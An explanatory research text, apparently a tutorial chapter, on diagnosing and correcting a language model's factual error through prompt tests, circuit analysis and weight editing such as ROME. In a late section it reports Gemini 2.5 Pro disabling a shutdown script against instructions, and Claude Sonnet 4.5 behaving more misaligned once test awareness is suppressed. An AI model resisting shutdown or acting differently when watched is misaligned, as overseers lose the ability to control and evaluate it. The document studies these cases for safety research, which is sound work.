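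The training included the right answers, so these fix rates measure whether a correction carries over to a new wording, and more than half the time it didn't. The five examples in the prompt were other questions with their answers, so the comparison doesn't show that MHM is better than supplying the missing fact. The results also combine enrichment and extraction errors, so they show that the extra term helps, but not that each part of it repairs the failure it was designed for.

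### How ROME rewrites one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more direct method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Many later methods build on it.

An MLP layer has two weight matrices with a non-linear step between them. The first matrix and the non-linear step turn the vector at a token into a pattern of neuron activity, and the second matrix turns that pattern into the layer's output. ROME treats the second matrix, $W$, as a store of facts. The pattern at the last token of a subject's name is the key $k$, and the output is the value $v$, so $Wk \approx v$. To correct Keller's post, the investigator would take three steps:

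1. Find the key $k_*$ by averaging the pattern at "Keller" over texts that end with the name. Meng and colleagues put short random passages before the name so that the key doesn't depend on one context.
2. Search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "finance" when it replaces the layer's output at "Keller". A penalty discourages values that change how the model continues "Anna Keller is a".
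3. Change $W$ so that it maps $k_*$ to $v_*$, while changing its output for other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in the store, and let the columns of $V$ be their values. Meng and colleagues assume that $W$ is the best least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that $WKK^T = VK^T$. The new matrix $\hat{W}$ should also fit them as well as possible, but with one added condition:

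$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$, here a vector, handles the condition. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. Subtracting the equation for $W$ and writing $C$ for $KK^T$ leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$. Solving this for $\hat{W}$, and then using the condition to find $\Lambda$, gives:

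$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The method is called rank-one because the change is one column multiplied by one row. The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, records which keys are common and which tend to resemble one another.

#### A worked example

Real keys have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how side effects arise. Let $C$ be the identity matrix, the key $(1, 0)$, the old value $(1, 0)$ and the new value $(0, 1)$. Then $\Lambda = (0, 1) - (1, 0) = (-1, 1)$, and the change to the matrix is

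$$\hat{W} - W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix maps $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, as intended. It also shifts the output for a neighbouring key, $(0.3, 0.95)$, by $0.3 \times (-1, 1) = (-0.3, 0.3)$. That key might belong to another minister, and the edit was not meant to change anything about them. A key of $(0, 1)$ has no overlap with the edited key, so its output stays the same.

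With a different $C$, the side effects fall elsewhere. For any other key $k$, the shift is

$$\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

Suppose the two coordinates of the stored keys tend to rise together, so that $C$ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.3 elsewhere. The neighbour's output now shifts by only $(-0.015, 0.015)$. The method protects common kinds of keys like this one but allows larger changes for rare ones. For example, the output for the unusual key $(0.3, -0.95)$ shifts by $(-0.585, 0.585)$, compared with $(-0.3, 0.3)$ before.

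Later methods don't require the edit to produce the new value exactly. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula in which $\lambda$ controls how strongly the edit avoids changing other outputs. In the example with the identity matrix, $\lambda = 0.25$ makes the edit 80% as large. The target key then produces $(0.2, 0.8)$ instead of $(0, 1)$, and the neighbour's output shifts by $(-0.24, 0.24)$. MEMIT, a successor to ROME by the same group, spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

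#### Early results

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model, such as "Pierre Curie worked in medicine." After an edit to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 99.9% of the original prompts and 99.1% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the old answer was still more probable in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the targeted answer just as reliably, but kept the old answer for only 10.3% of the similar subjects.

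These figures are impressive, but CounterFact replaces true statements with false ones, so it doesn't test whether an edit can correct a hallucination. The test also compares only two answers, and the edited model might write neither of them.

### Why the edit would leave the error about Lund

ROME changes the output for Keller's key. Lund's name produces a different key, so the edit affects Lund only as far as the two keys overlap.

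Suppose the edit lowers Keller's score by 4, from +1.2 to −2.8. If the effect on Lund is 10% as large, Lund's score falls from +1.1 to +0.7 and the model still answers "prime minister". If the score changes in proportion to the overlap, an overlap above 27.5% would correct Lund by accident. But an equal overlap with a real prime minister's key would lower that person's score, and could turn a right answer into a wrong one if "prime" had only a narrow lead.

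The edit can correct the model's answer about Keller even though the prompt tests suggest that "Norland" causes the error. The search for a new value continues until "finance" is strong enough to outweigh "prime", so the edit overrides the effect of "Norland" without removing it. A successful edit is therefore not evidence that the model had stored a false fact about Keller.

Also editing what the model stores for Lund would correct its answers about him only, not about other ministers. Editing what it stores for "Norland" is risky because that could also affect correct answers about Berg. A more promising repair would train the model's recall on finance ministers from many countries, and include real prime ministers so that it doesn't learn to avoid "prime minister". If the problem is that "Norland" draws attention away from the name, the investigator could also try increasing the relevant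 head's attention to the name while the model runs.

### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit partly by causal tracing, and their edits worked best, on average, in roughly the layers that tracing had identified. This seemed to support both the method and the account of where models store facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the link holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J got right and edited each one at nine different layers. They measured an edit's success as the increase in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest increase possible. If tracing is a good guide, an edit should work better in layers where that fact has a strong tracing effect.

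It didn't. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. They also measured how much of the variation in success each factor could explain:

| Information used to predict success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Much of the variation behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from the contrast between the last layer and the rest, because ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. Since edits succeeded almost everywhere else, there was little other variation for tracing to predict.

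Other experiments by Hase and colleagues answer much of this objection. They repeated the analysis with paraphrases, side effects, other editing methods and a second model. They also tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the right answer from a noisy version of the subject's name, which closely resembles causal tracing. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

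Many layers may be able to store a fact, even though only some do. An edit in one layer could then override what other layers contribute. Causal tracing may therefore correctly identify where the model carries a fact without identifying the best layer to edit. It is still useful for choosing which token to edit, because ROME works best at the last token of the subject's name.

#### Editing the layers that look facts up

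Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that tracing effects on the output is a poor guide to editing, but argue that a better understanding of how models recall facts can help. They distinguish the MLP layers that look up facts (enrichment) from the components that later read them out (extraction). They argue that output tracing tends to favour the extraction components, and that after an edit there, a different kind of prompt can still elicit the old fact.

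To find the lookup layers for facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained linear probes and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. For CounterFact, they used path patching to find the components that directly affect the answer, and then the MLP layers that act through those components. They then fine-tuned only the chosen parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, changing the same number of parameters for each selection method.

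Edits to the lookup layers held up better than edits guided by output tracing when the researchers asked the question in multiple-choice form, and when they retrained the model on half of the old facts and checked whether the other half came back. Edits guided by output tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

This is good evidence that knowing what a component does can improve an edit. But Guo and colleagues wanted to remove facts that the models recalled correctly. If the model has stored "finance" for Keller, the lookup layers may be working properly, and editing them would target the wrong step.

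#### Later results

Research from 2026 suggests that the value of tracing depends on the model and the kind of fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success were almost perfectly correlated across layers (0.98). In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked well in many layers with weak tracing effects. Two other ways of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so faulty measurement is unlikely to explain the gap.

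*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process speech, layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects gave better and more specific edits. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found smaller differences in a model that handles images. Edits to traced layers succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 94.8% for edits to the last three layers. Choosing layers separately for each input raised the success rate to 96.0%, but the edits carried over to rephrased inputs slightly less often.

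Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. *Moir* (2026) reports that the peak for Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model learned to follow instructions. An investigator should therefore trace several wordings of the fact in the exact version of the model that made the error.

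Some facts may not have a single location. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) used tracing in GPT-J to locate formulas and verbal descriptions of rules in layers 2–4, and instances of those rules in layers 13–15. Its method therefore updates different groups of layers separately.

Other researchers have stopped using tracing to choose the layer. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) chooses it using gradients for both the old and the new answer. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer that responds most strongly to the fact, then edits it together with its two neighbours. For Keller, the simplest approach is to try several layers on facts about other ministers and keep the one with the best fix and break rates.

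#### Using an edit to find components

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) reverse the usual order. They edit a fact with MEMIT, make attribution graphs before and after the edit, and look for features whose activity changed. In their main example, they edit the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris.

Across 500 edits to Gemma-2-2B, an average of 96.2% of the features in each graph became more active. The share fell to 14.0% when the researchers counted only changes larger than those on prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected.

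The features were tested on 24 edits by changing their activity in the unedited model. The top 5% of the features that gained activity raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, relative to the average token. An equally large set chosen by influence in the graph raised it by 5.90. The features that lost activity lowered the old answer's logit no more than influential features did.

The transcoder that supplies the features was trained on the original model, and it fits the edited model less well on exactly the prompts that the edit affects. A score for how well the features can replace the model's own computation fell by about 0.3 on those prompts but hardly changed on prompts about similar subjects. A graph of the Keller prompt made after an edit would therefore be less reliable than one made before it. Because an edit can override the cause of an error, the features that change may also show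 how the edit works but not what caused the error.

### Do edits correct real hallucinations?

An edit can look successful because the model was already answering correctly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that Llama2-7B correctly answered 37–61% of the questions in three common test sets before any editing. They built HalluEditBench from questions that each model had answered wrongly, about 2,000 for each of three models.

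Some methods did much worse on these verified errors than on older tests. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, scored almost 100% on the older tests but only about 60% on HalluEditBench for two of the models. The two best methods for answering the original question left the model's weights unchanged. GRACE stores corrections in a separate memory, and the other method states the new fact in the prompt.

Correcting a model's answer to the original question often had little effect on its answers to related ones. HalluEditBench tested this with rewordings, yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and reversed questions. Only supplying the fact in the prompt clearly improved these answers. Other methods improved them slightly or made them worse.

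The benchmark also tests implied facts. If a company has a new chief scientist, the answer to "Where was the company's chief scientist born?" may change too. Most methods scored lower on such questions than the unedited model, and supplying the fact in the prompt helped only slightly. The unedited models got some implied facts right even though they got the basic fact wrong, perhaps because they had memorised those answers separately. An investigator therefore needs to ask about implied facts both before and after the edit.

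When the researchers said a corrected answer was wrong, the model they had supplied with the fact gave up the correction more easily than models edited in other ways.

#### Free generation and successive edits

Some tests also make editing look more effective than it is. Teacher forcing gives the model the correct answer up to each word, so it has to predict only the next one. A test may also stop the model once its answer is as long as the expected one, or give credit for each matching token. If the expected answer is "finance minister", the answer "prime minister" could score 50%.

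Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this kind of test with a more realistic one. In the realistic version, the prompt includes instructions, the model writes freely until it stops, and another language model grades the answer. They used questions from three standard datasets that each model had answered wrongly. These are the results for Llama-2, with the last two columns showing what happened when they made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another:

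| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

The six methods averaged 38.5% for a single edit. WISE and GRACE, which both add a separate memory, lowered the average; the other four averaged 52%. The best method still failed on almost four questions in ten.

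Much of the drop came from no longer cutting answers off at the expected length. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B, this change lowered ROME's success rate from 95.4% to 47.8%. Some edited models produced the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. When one was asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, the output was "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

GRACE's poor result here differs from HalluEditBench, where it was among the best, probably because HalluEditBench scored it on the same question used for the edit, while Yang and colleagues added instructions before the question. In their test on Llama-3-8B, adding instructions reduced GRACE's success from 99.2% to 0.3%, even when they cut the answers to the expected length. GRACE therefore seems to correct the model's answer to a particular prompt more than its knowledge of the fact.

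Repeated editing did even more damage. After 1,000 edits with ROME or MEMIT, models had lost nearly all the corrections and unrelated answers. Models edited with FT-M kept about half of the corrections but also lost most unrelated answers. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits together, but no method that Yang and colleagues tested with larger batches reached 30%. Correcting the ministers of Norland and then of other countries one at a time could therefore ruin the model long before the list was complete.

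#### Measuring side effects

An edit's side effects are easy to underestimate. Liu and colleagues examined 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a dataset often used to check whether an edit has changed other facts. Before any edit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the dataset's answer on only about 33% of them, and even then it almost never used exactly the expected words. On the questions where it disagreed, it still got 37.6% of the answer tokens right under teacher forcing, where the model is given the correct preceding tokens, because the start of an answer often makes the rest easy to predict. After "Massachusetts", a model may predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

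Another common test checks only whether the old answer is still more probable than the new one. Suppose that in a prompt about a real prime minister, the model gives "prime" a probability of 90% and "finance" 10%, and an edit to Keller changes these to 60% and 40%. The test would detect no side effect because "prime" is still more probable.

Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's full predictions before and after the edit. One way is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed:

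$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is a token's probability before the edit and $q_i$ is its probability afterwards. For the prime minister, the result is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.23$. The measure detects the change without a list of correct answers, but it doesn't show whether the answer got better or worse, so the investigator should also read the answers.

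### Testing the Keller edit

The investigator should start with the original two-by-two prompts, because they can show whether the edit corrected one fact or repaired the shared cause. The table shows a hypothetical case in which rewriting Keller's fact lowers Keller's score by 4 and the other people's scores by 10% as much. Berg's score was originally +6.

| Prompt | Before | After rewriting Keller's fact | After removing the effect of "Norland" on finance ministers |
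|---|---|---|---|
| "In Norland, Anna Keller served as" | +1.2 | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| "In Europe, Anna Keller served as" | −0.8 | −4.8 | −0.8 |
| "In Norland, Maria Lund served as" | +1.1 | +0.7 | −0.9 |
| "In Europe, Maria Lund served as" | −0.9 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| "In Norland, Tomas Berg served as" | +6.0 | +5.6 | Still positive |

After the rewrite, the model answers correctly about Keller, but naming Norland still raises both finance ministers' scores by 2.0, so the cause of the error remains. If the repair removes the cause, naming the country no longer affects either minister's score.

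The investigator should then ask further questions before and after the edit, and let the model finish each answer:

- **Rewordings.** These should include questions, a short biography and a multiple-choice version, with and without instructions before them. The edit should not have used any of these wordings.
- **The reverse question.** "Who was finance minister of Norland?" has at least two right answers, Keller and Lund, so a date is needed to single out Keller. Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so a wrong answer here may require a second edit.
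- **Implied facts.** The model should be able to say who ran Norland's finance ministry when Keller was in office, and whether Keller ever led the government.
- **Other facts about Keller.** The edit changes the output for Keller's key, so it could also affect answers about Keller's birthplace or education.
- **Unrelated office-holders.** Berg, prime ministers of other countries and ministers with other posts should keep their original answers. The investigator should compare the full predictions as well as the top answer.

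One successful edit could be luck, so the investigator should repeat the procedure for about 30 finance ministers, starting from a fresh copy of the model each time, and then make the same edits one after another in a single copy. If the corrections work only in the fresh copies, the method can fix an isolated error but is unsuitable for maintaining a list of ministers.

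## How prompt tests and circuit analysis guide each other

The Keller investigation has moved in one direction, from prompt tests to components to an edit. In practice an investigator goes back and forth. A finding about an attention head suggests new prompts, the model's answers to them may not fit the explanation, and then the investigator has to look inside the model again. These are the main decisions along the way:

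| What the investigator finds | What to do next |
|---|---|
| The error appears in only a few samples or one wording | Write more prompts, because there is nothing stable to trace yet |
| Two explanations fit the prompt tests but call for different corrections | Patch a matched pair |
| Different heads matter for different error prompts | Sort the prompts by head and look for what each group has in common |
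| A head or feature responds to something the prompts have kept constant | Vary it in new prompts |
| Suppressing the head changes nothing | Look for a second path before dropping the head |
| The explanation makes a wrong prediction about new prompts | Check the test once, then revise or discard the explanation |
| The remaining explanations call for the same correction | Stop and try the correction |

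### When to look inside the model

Patching takes much more work than writing another prompt, so the investigator should first ask whether the patching result could change the correction. In the test with invented names, for example, the expected score after "In Norland" is about +3.0 if "prime" outweighs "finance" and about +1.4 if "Norland" stops the model from using the name.

Suppose a dozen invented names average +2.2, with a standard error of 0.4, so the average is two standard errors from either prediction. More names would make the average more precise, but it might stay at +2.2 because both explanations are partly right. Under the first explanation, the investigator would strengthen the signal for "finance", and under the second, they would increase a head's attention to the name. To choose between them, the investigator needs to measure the signal and the attention directly, which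 prompts can't do.

If no change to the prompt has lowered the score so far, the investigator has no reference run to patch from and should keep looking for one.

### A full turn on the Keller error

Suppose patching shows that the head in layer 22 affects the answer mostly through where it attends, and that it attends to "Norland", leaving less attention for "Keller". One explanation is that the head picks up whichever office the training text most often mentions with the country. If so, the error should also appear for other countries with one dominant office, and the wrong answer should change with the country. For example, if most of the text about a country is about its president, the model should misidentify that country's finance minister as its president.

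The patching result also fits a rival explanation, in which the head promotes "prime" after the name of any country.

To compare the two, the investigator sorts 30 new countries by the office that an open training corpus mentions most with each, and tests one finance minister from each country. The results might be:

| Ten countries each | If the head picks up the dominant office | If the head promotes "prime" after any country | Answers |
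|---|---|---|---|
| Text mostly mentions a prime minister | "Prime minister" | "Prime minister" | 8 "prime minister", 2 "finance minister" |
| Text mostly mentions a president | "President" | "Prime minister" | 7 "president", 3 "finance minister" |
| No office dominates | Mostly "finance minister" | "Prime minister" | 9 "finance minister", 1 "prime minister" |

Both explanations predict the apparent success in the first row, so it can't show which one is right. An investigator who tested only countries like Norland would have found support for whichever explanation they already preferred. The other two rows are strong evidence against the rival explanation.

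The investigator then suppresses the head in the 15 prompts where the model named the country's dominant office. This corrects six of the eight "prime minister" errors but only one of the seven "president" errors. The prediction about the model's answers was correct, but the head explains only some of the errors. A gap this large between the two groups would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so the investigator should repeat the test with more countries. If the gap remains, overshadowing is a general pattern in this model, but the head contributes mainly to false answers of "prime minister". The next step is to patch a pair of prompts about a country with a president.

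If the model had instead answered "finance minister" for the countries with presidents, the investigator would have had to ask what is special about prime ministers. For example, "prime minister" and "finance minister" end in the same word, which might make them easier to confuse than "president" and "finance minister". New prompts about justice ministers and central bank governors could test this without access to the model's internals.

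A component can also suggest what to vary in new prompts. In the Karpathy case, features for a familiar name turned off the refusal, so the obvious next step is to vary how familiar the name is.

### When to discard an explanation, and when to stop

A prediction can fail even when the explanation is right, because the investigator may have miscounted the mentions of an office or picked a finance minister who later became president. It is reasonable to check for such mistakes once. But if every failure leads to a new exception, the explanation no longer predicts anything, and the investigator should drop it. They should also drop it if suppressing random heads corrects as many errors as suppressing the heads thought to cause them.

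New prompts sometimes show that a finding about a model's internals is narrower than it seemed, as the reformatted action list did in the web-agent study. The investigator can then limit the explanation to the prompts where it works and report that limit.

Deciding when to stop is harder, because there is always another component to examine. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues recommend setting a time limit before exploring. They aim to learn within two weeks whether a line of research is working. If researchers still have no objective test of their idea when the time runs out, they should extend the limit at most once.

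They also recommend against basing this test only on interpretability concepts. In Keller's case, correctly predicting that the model will also call other countries' finance ministers "president" is better evidence than finding a feature labelled "heads of government".

Someone tracing an error in a model with billions of parameters can't realistically wait until they understand the model completely. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes tiny networks that researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters and failed to fully understand it. Hilton concludes that the field should work more on fully understanding slightly complex models. When tracing an error, a good point to stop is when further results would no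 longer change the choice of correction.

### A documented case: wrong answers to multiple-choice questions

A study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) followed most of these steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions. When the researchers put a statement of a harmful purpose before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%.

The model could answer the questions, but it gave false answers when the user stated a harmful purpose. These errors are closer to refusals than to failures of recall, so they are not hallucinations. The study is still useful here because the researchers had to find out why a model gives a false answer when it could give the right one.

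With two options, 48.1% is about what guessing would produce. If some late step had reversed every right answer, accuracy would have fallen to zero. But a step that reversed about half of them would give the same figure as guessing, so the prompt test couldn't settle the matter. The researchers looked inside the model to compare three explanations:

- **The harmful purpose changes which option the model represents as correct.** A feature for correct answers was still more active on the right option in about 93% of the questions, so this could explain only a few of the errors.
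- **The model selects the right option, and a later layer reverses the choice.** The attention heads that normally copy the right option forward often attended to the wrong one. The problem therefore arose before any late reversal.
- **Features related to refusal disrupt the attention of these heads.** The researchers found a feature that is usually active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. Weakening it brought accuracy back to 93%.

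The details of the third explanation also changed during the study. The researchers found that the refusal feature interacted with features that detect harmful phrases, which lowered the heads' attention by 3.4 standard deviations more than the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. They found no significant interaction between the refusal feature and the feature for correct answers, although it was natural to guess that the first acts directly against the second.

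The researchers then used the circuit to look for related behaviour. They found another feature that interacted with the refusal feature in this way and was active when users listed medical symptoms. The model typically declines to diagnose these users and tells them to see a doctor. They found a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a real one. These examples are only starting points, but the researchers might not have connected them with multiple-choice questions if they had studied only the model's answers.

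A further prompt test showed that the base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, still answered every question correctly when the prompt stated a harmful purpose. The later training must therefore have contributed to the behaviour, although the base model may already have contained some of the components.

Anthropic asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The explanation is also incomplete. If harmful phrases draw attention away from the right option, weakening the harm feature there should restore the right answer, but it did not always do so. The 93% comes from the same questions the researchers used to study the feature, so a new set would provide a stronger test.

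### How far behaviour can settle the question

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give prompt tests and circuit analysis. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers can't use internal evidence to identify what a model's states are unless they also test its behaviour in many contexts.

Friedman and Duede's best argument concerns linear probes for truth. Suppose a probe separates true statements from false ones. Most of the true statements may also be common knowledge or widely believed by experts, so the probe could have learned to detect one of those properties instead. They mention a classifier trained on affirmative statements that failed on negated ones, which suggests that it had not learned to detect truth in general.

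Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for a trial without believing it. To tell the two apart, an observer has to change the evidence and the stakes and see whether the lawyer still treats the claim as true. Training a probe on one set of labelled sentences does not test for this difference.

The same problem arises for Keller on a smaller scale. A probe that reads "finance minister" from the vector at "Keller" might respond to any politician who trained as an economist. The investigator could check this by testing the probe on economists who ran other ministries.

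One reply is that this argument applies less to patching, which can rule out some explanations that a probe can't. Barez and colleagues noted that behavioural tests also have limits, because different computations can give the same answers. Friedman and Duede still want researchers to use internal methods, but combined with demanding tests of behaviour. This combination is most important for broad claims, such as that a model has beliefs. A narrow claim, such as that a signal for "finance" reaches the last position in one sentence, needs less support.

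#### Simple methods first

Nanda and colleagues take a similar position for practical reasons. They recommend starting with the methods that take the least effort, such as prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and moving on to more demanding ones only when these fail.

The main example is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving math problems in a computer terminal when it learned that the system would shut it down before it had finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and comply. When the researchers added a statement that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time. They ended the investigation without examining the model's internal activity.

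The case shows how much a good prompt test can achieve. But a firm instruction might also have overridden some other cause of the behaviour, so the result is stronger evidence that the clarification works than that confusion was the only cause.

Google DeepMind's researchers also think that rigour comes from trying to refute a hypothesis with evidence from several sources. They don't consider internal methods inherently more rigorous than prompt tests, and in their experience both can mislead.

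The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this approach sets the wrong standard. If researchers always compare internal methods on practical tasks with methods that need fewer resources, the methods that survive will be those that win the comparison, which may not be those that improve understanding. Similarly, a reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity and that their benefits are very hard to predict.

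The history of the features for known and unknown names supports the critics to some extent. According to Nanda and colleagues, researchers found these features by chance while studying hallucinations with sparse autoencoders. An investigator who uses only prompts can test only ideas they already have. But Nanda and colleagues accept this and still recommend sparse autoencoders for finding unexpected things. Starting with prompts seems clearly right for an error as specific as Keller's, where the investigator can list the likely causes in advance.

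#### When models reason less openly

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a reason to expect that simple methods will become less reliable. Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning works only if the important reasoning appears there. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring models' internal activity.

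This is a serious problem for investigations that begin with the model's written reasoning, as the Gemini 2.5 Pro investigation did. It matters less for prompt tests. The Keller error occurs in a single token with no written reasoning before it, but the investigator can still change the country and measure the score.

Prompt tests have a different weakness, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction that represents awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. No one has shown that this awareness affects answers to questions about finance ministers, but the possibility is a reason to include prompts that look like ordinary requests.

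The positions overlap. Lindsey's team found its direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, a very simple internal method, and Nanda and colleagues use the case as a model for their own approach. Lindsey also writes that the team has shifted its focus from fully decomposing models to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

### Automated investigation

Much of the loop is repetitive, so researchers have begun to give it to AI agents. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a system in which four agents do most of the work:

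- The hypothesis agent proposes an explanation, using a database of 13,000 studies on how AI models work.
- The experiment agent tests it with methods from a library of 32.
- The verification agent checks that the reported results come from completed experiments, and that supported conclusions still hold with other methods, datasets or models.
- The iteration agent decides whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment, with help from a separate review by another model.

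The system stops when the conclusions hold up or it reaches its revision limit. A person chooses the question and the standard for success.

Wang and colleagues had the system reproduce 16 published papers. It ran the experiments more reliably than Claude Code (a general coding agent) and an earlier automated research system. This is useful evidence that it can carry out known methods, but finding the unknown cause of an error is harder than reproducing a paper, which specifies what to look for.

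In one of its own investigations, the system found that models from six families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, can confuse a fact with what someone believes about it. For example, a model may correctly answer that the 2026 World Cup final takes place in New Jersey. But if the prompt states that James believes it is in Los Angeles, the model may answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final really is, or "New Jersey" when asked what James believes.

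It then searched for the attention heads responsible in Pythia-1B, a small open model, and set their outputs to zero:

| | Right answers about the fact | Right answers about the person's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 78% | 86% |
| One head in layer 4 set to zero | 71% | 34% |
| Heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 set to zero | 21% | 100% |

The two interventions have clearly different effects, and the first hardly changed how well the model predicts ordinary text. The results suggest that the heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 help the model keep to a fact it has learned when the prompt contains a conflicting claim. The 100% doesn't show that the model became better at reasoning about beliefs, because a model that simply repeated the place in the prompt would get every belief right and every fact wrong, and the last row is close to that. Repeating the test with more realistic replacement values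 than zero would also help.

Other tools help an agent or a person form the first hypothesis. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an internal vector in words and another copy to rebuild the vector from the description. On a benchmark where agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, they did better with these descriptions than without them.

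This seems to conflict with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, where tools for reading internal activity gave agents no advantage. But agents there had to predict the effect of a change to the prompt, whereas the earlier task was to discover what someone had trained into a model. Such tools may be more useful for suggesting an explanation than for testing it.

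The descriptions can also be wrong. Training rewards a description if the second copy can rebuild the vector from it, whether or not the description is true, and *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that the model writing it can hallucinate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, including changes to the prompt. If a description of the vector at "Keller" mentioned a finance minister, the investigator would need to check it with independent methods too.

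### Who can run both halves

Anthropic's researchers could trace the multiple-choice errors because they had access to Claude's internal activity. Outsiders can only send prompts to a closed model. Similarly, the system in the *Mechanist* study tested GPT, Gemini and Claude for errors about beliefs, but it traced the errors in Pythia and OLMo, whose developers have published the weights from many stages of training.

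The tools are becoming easier to use on open models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a library for finding circuits made of features. Tools for finding, displaying and checking such circuits were previously spread across several libraries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and trained describers for popular open models.

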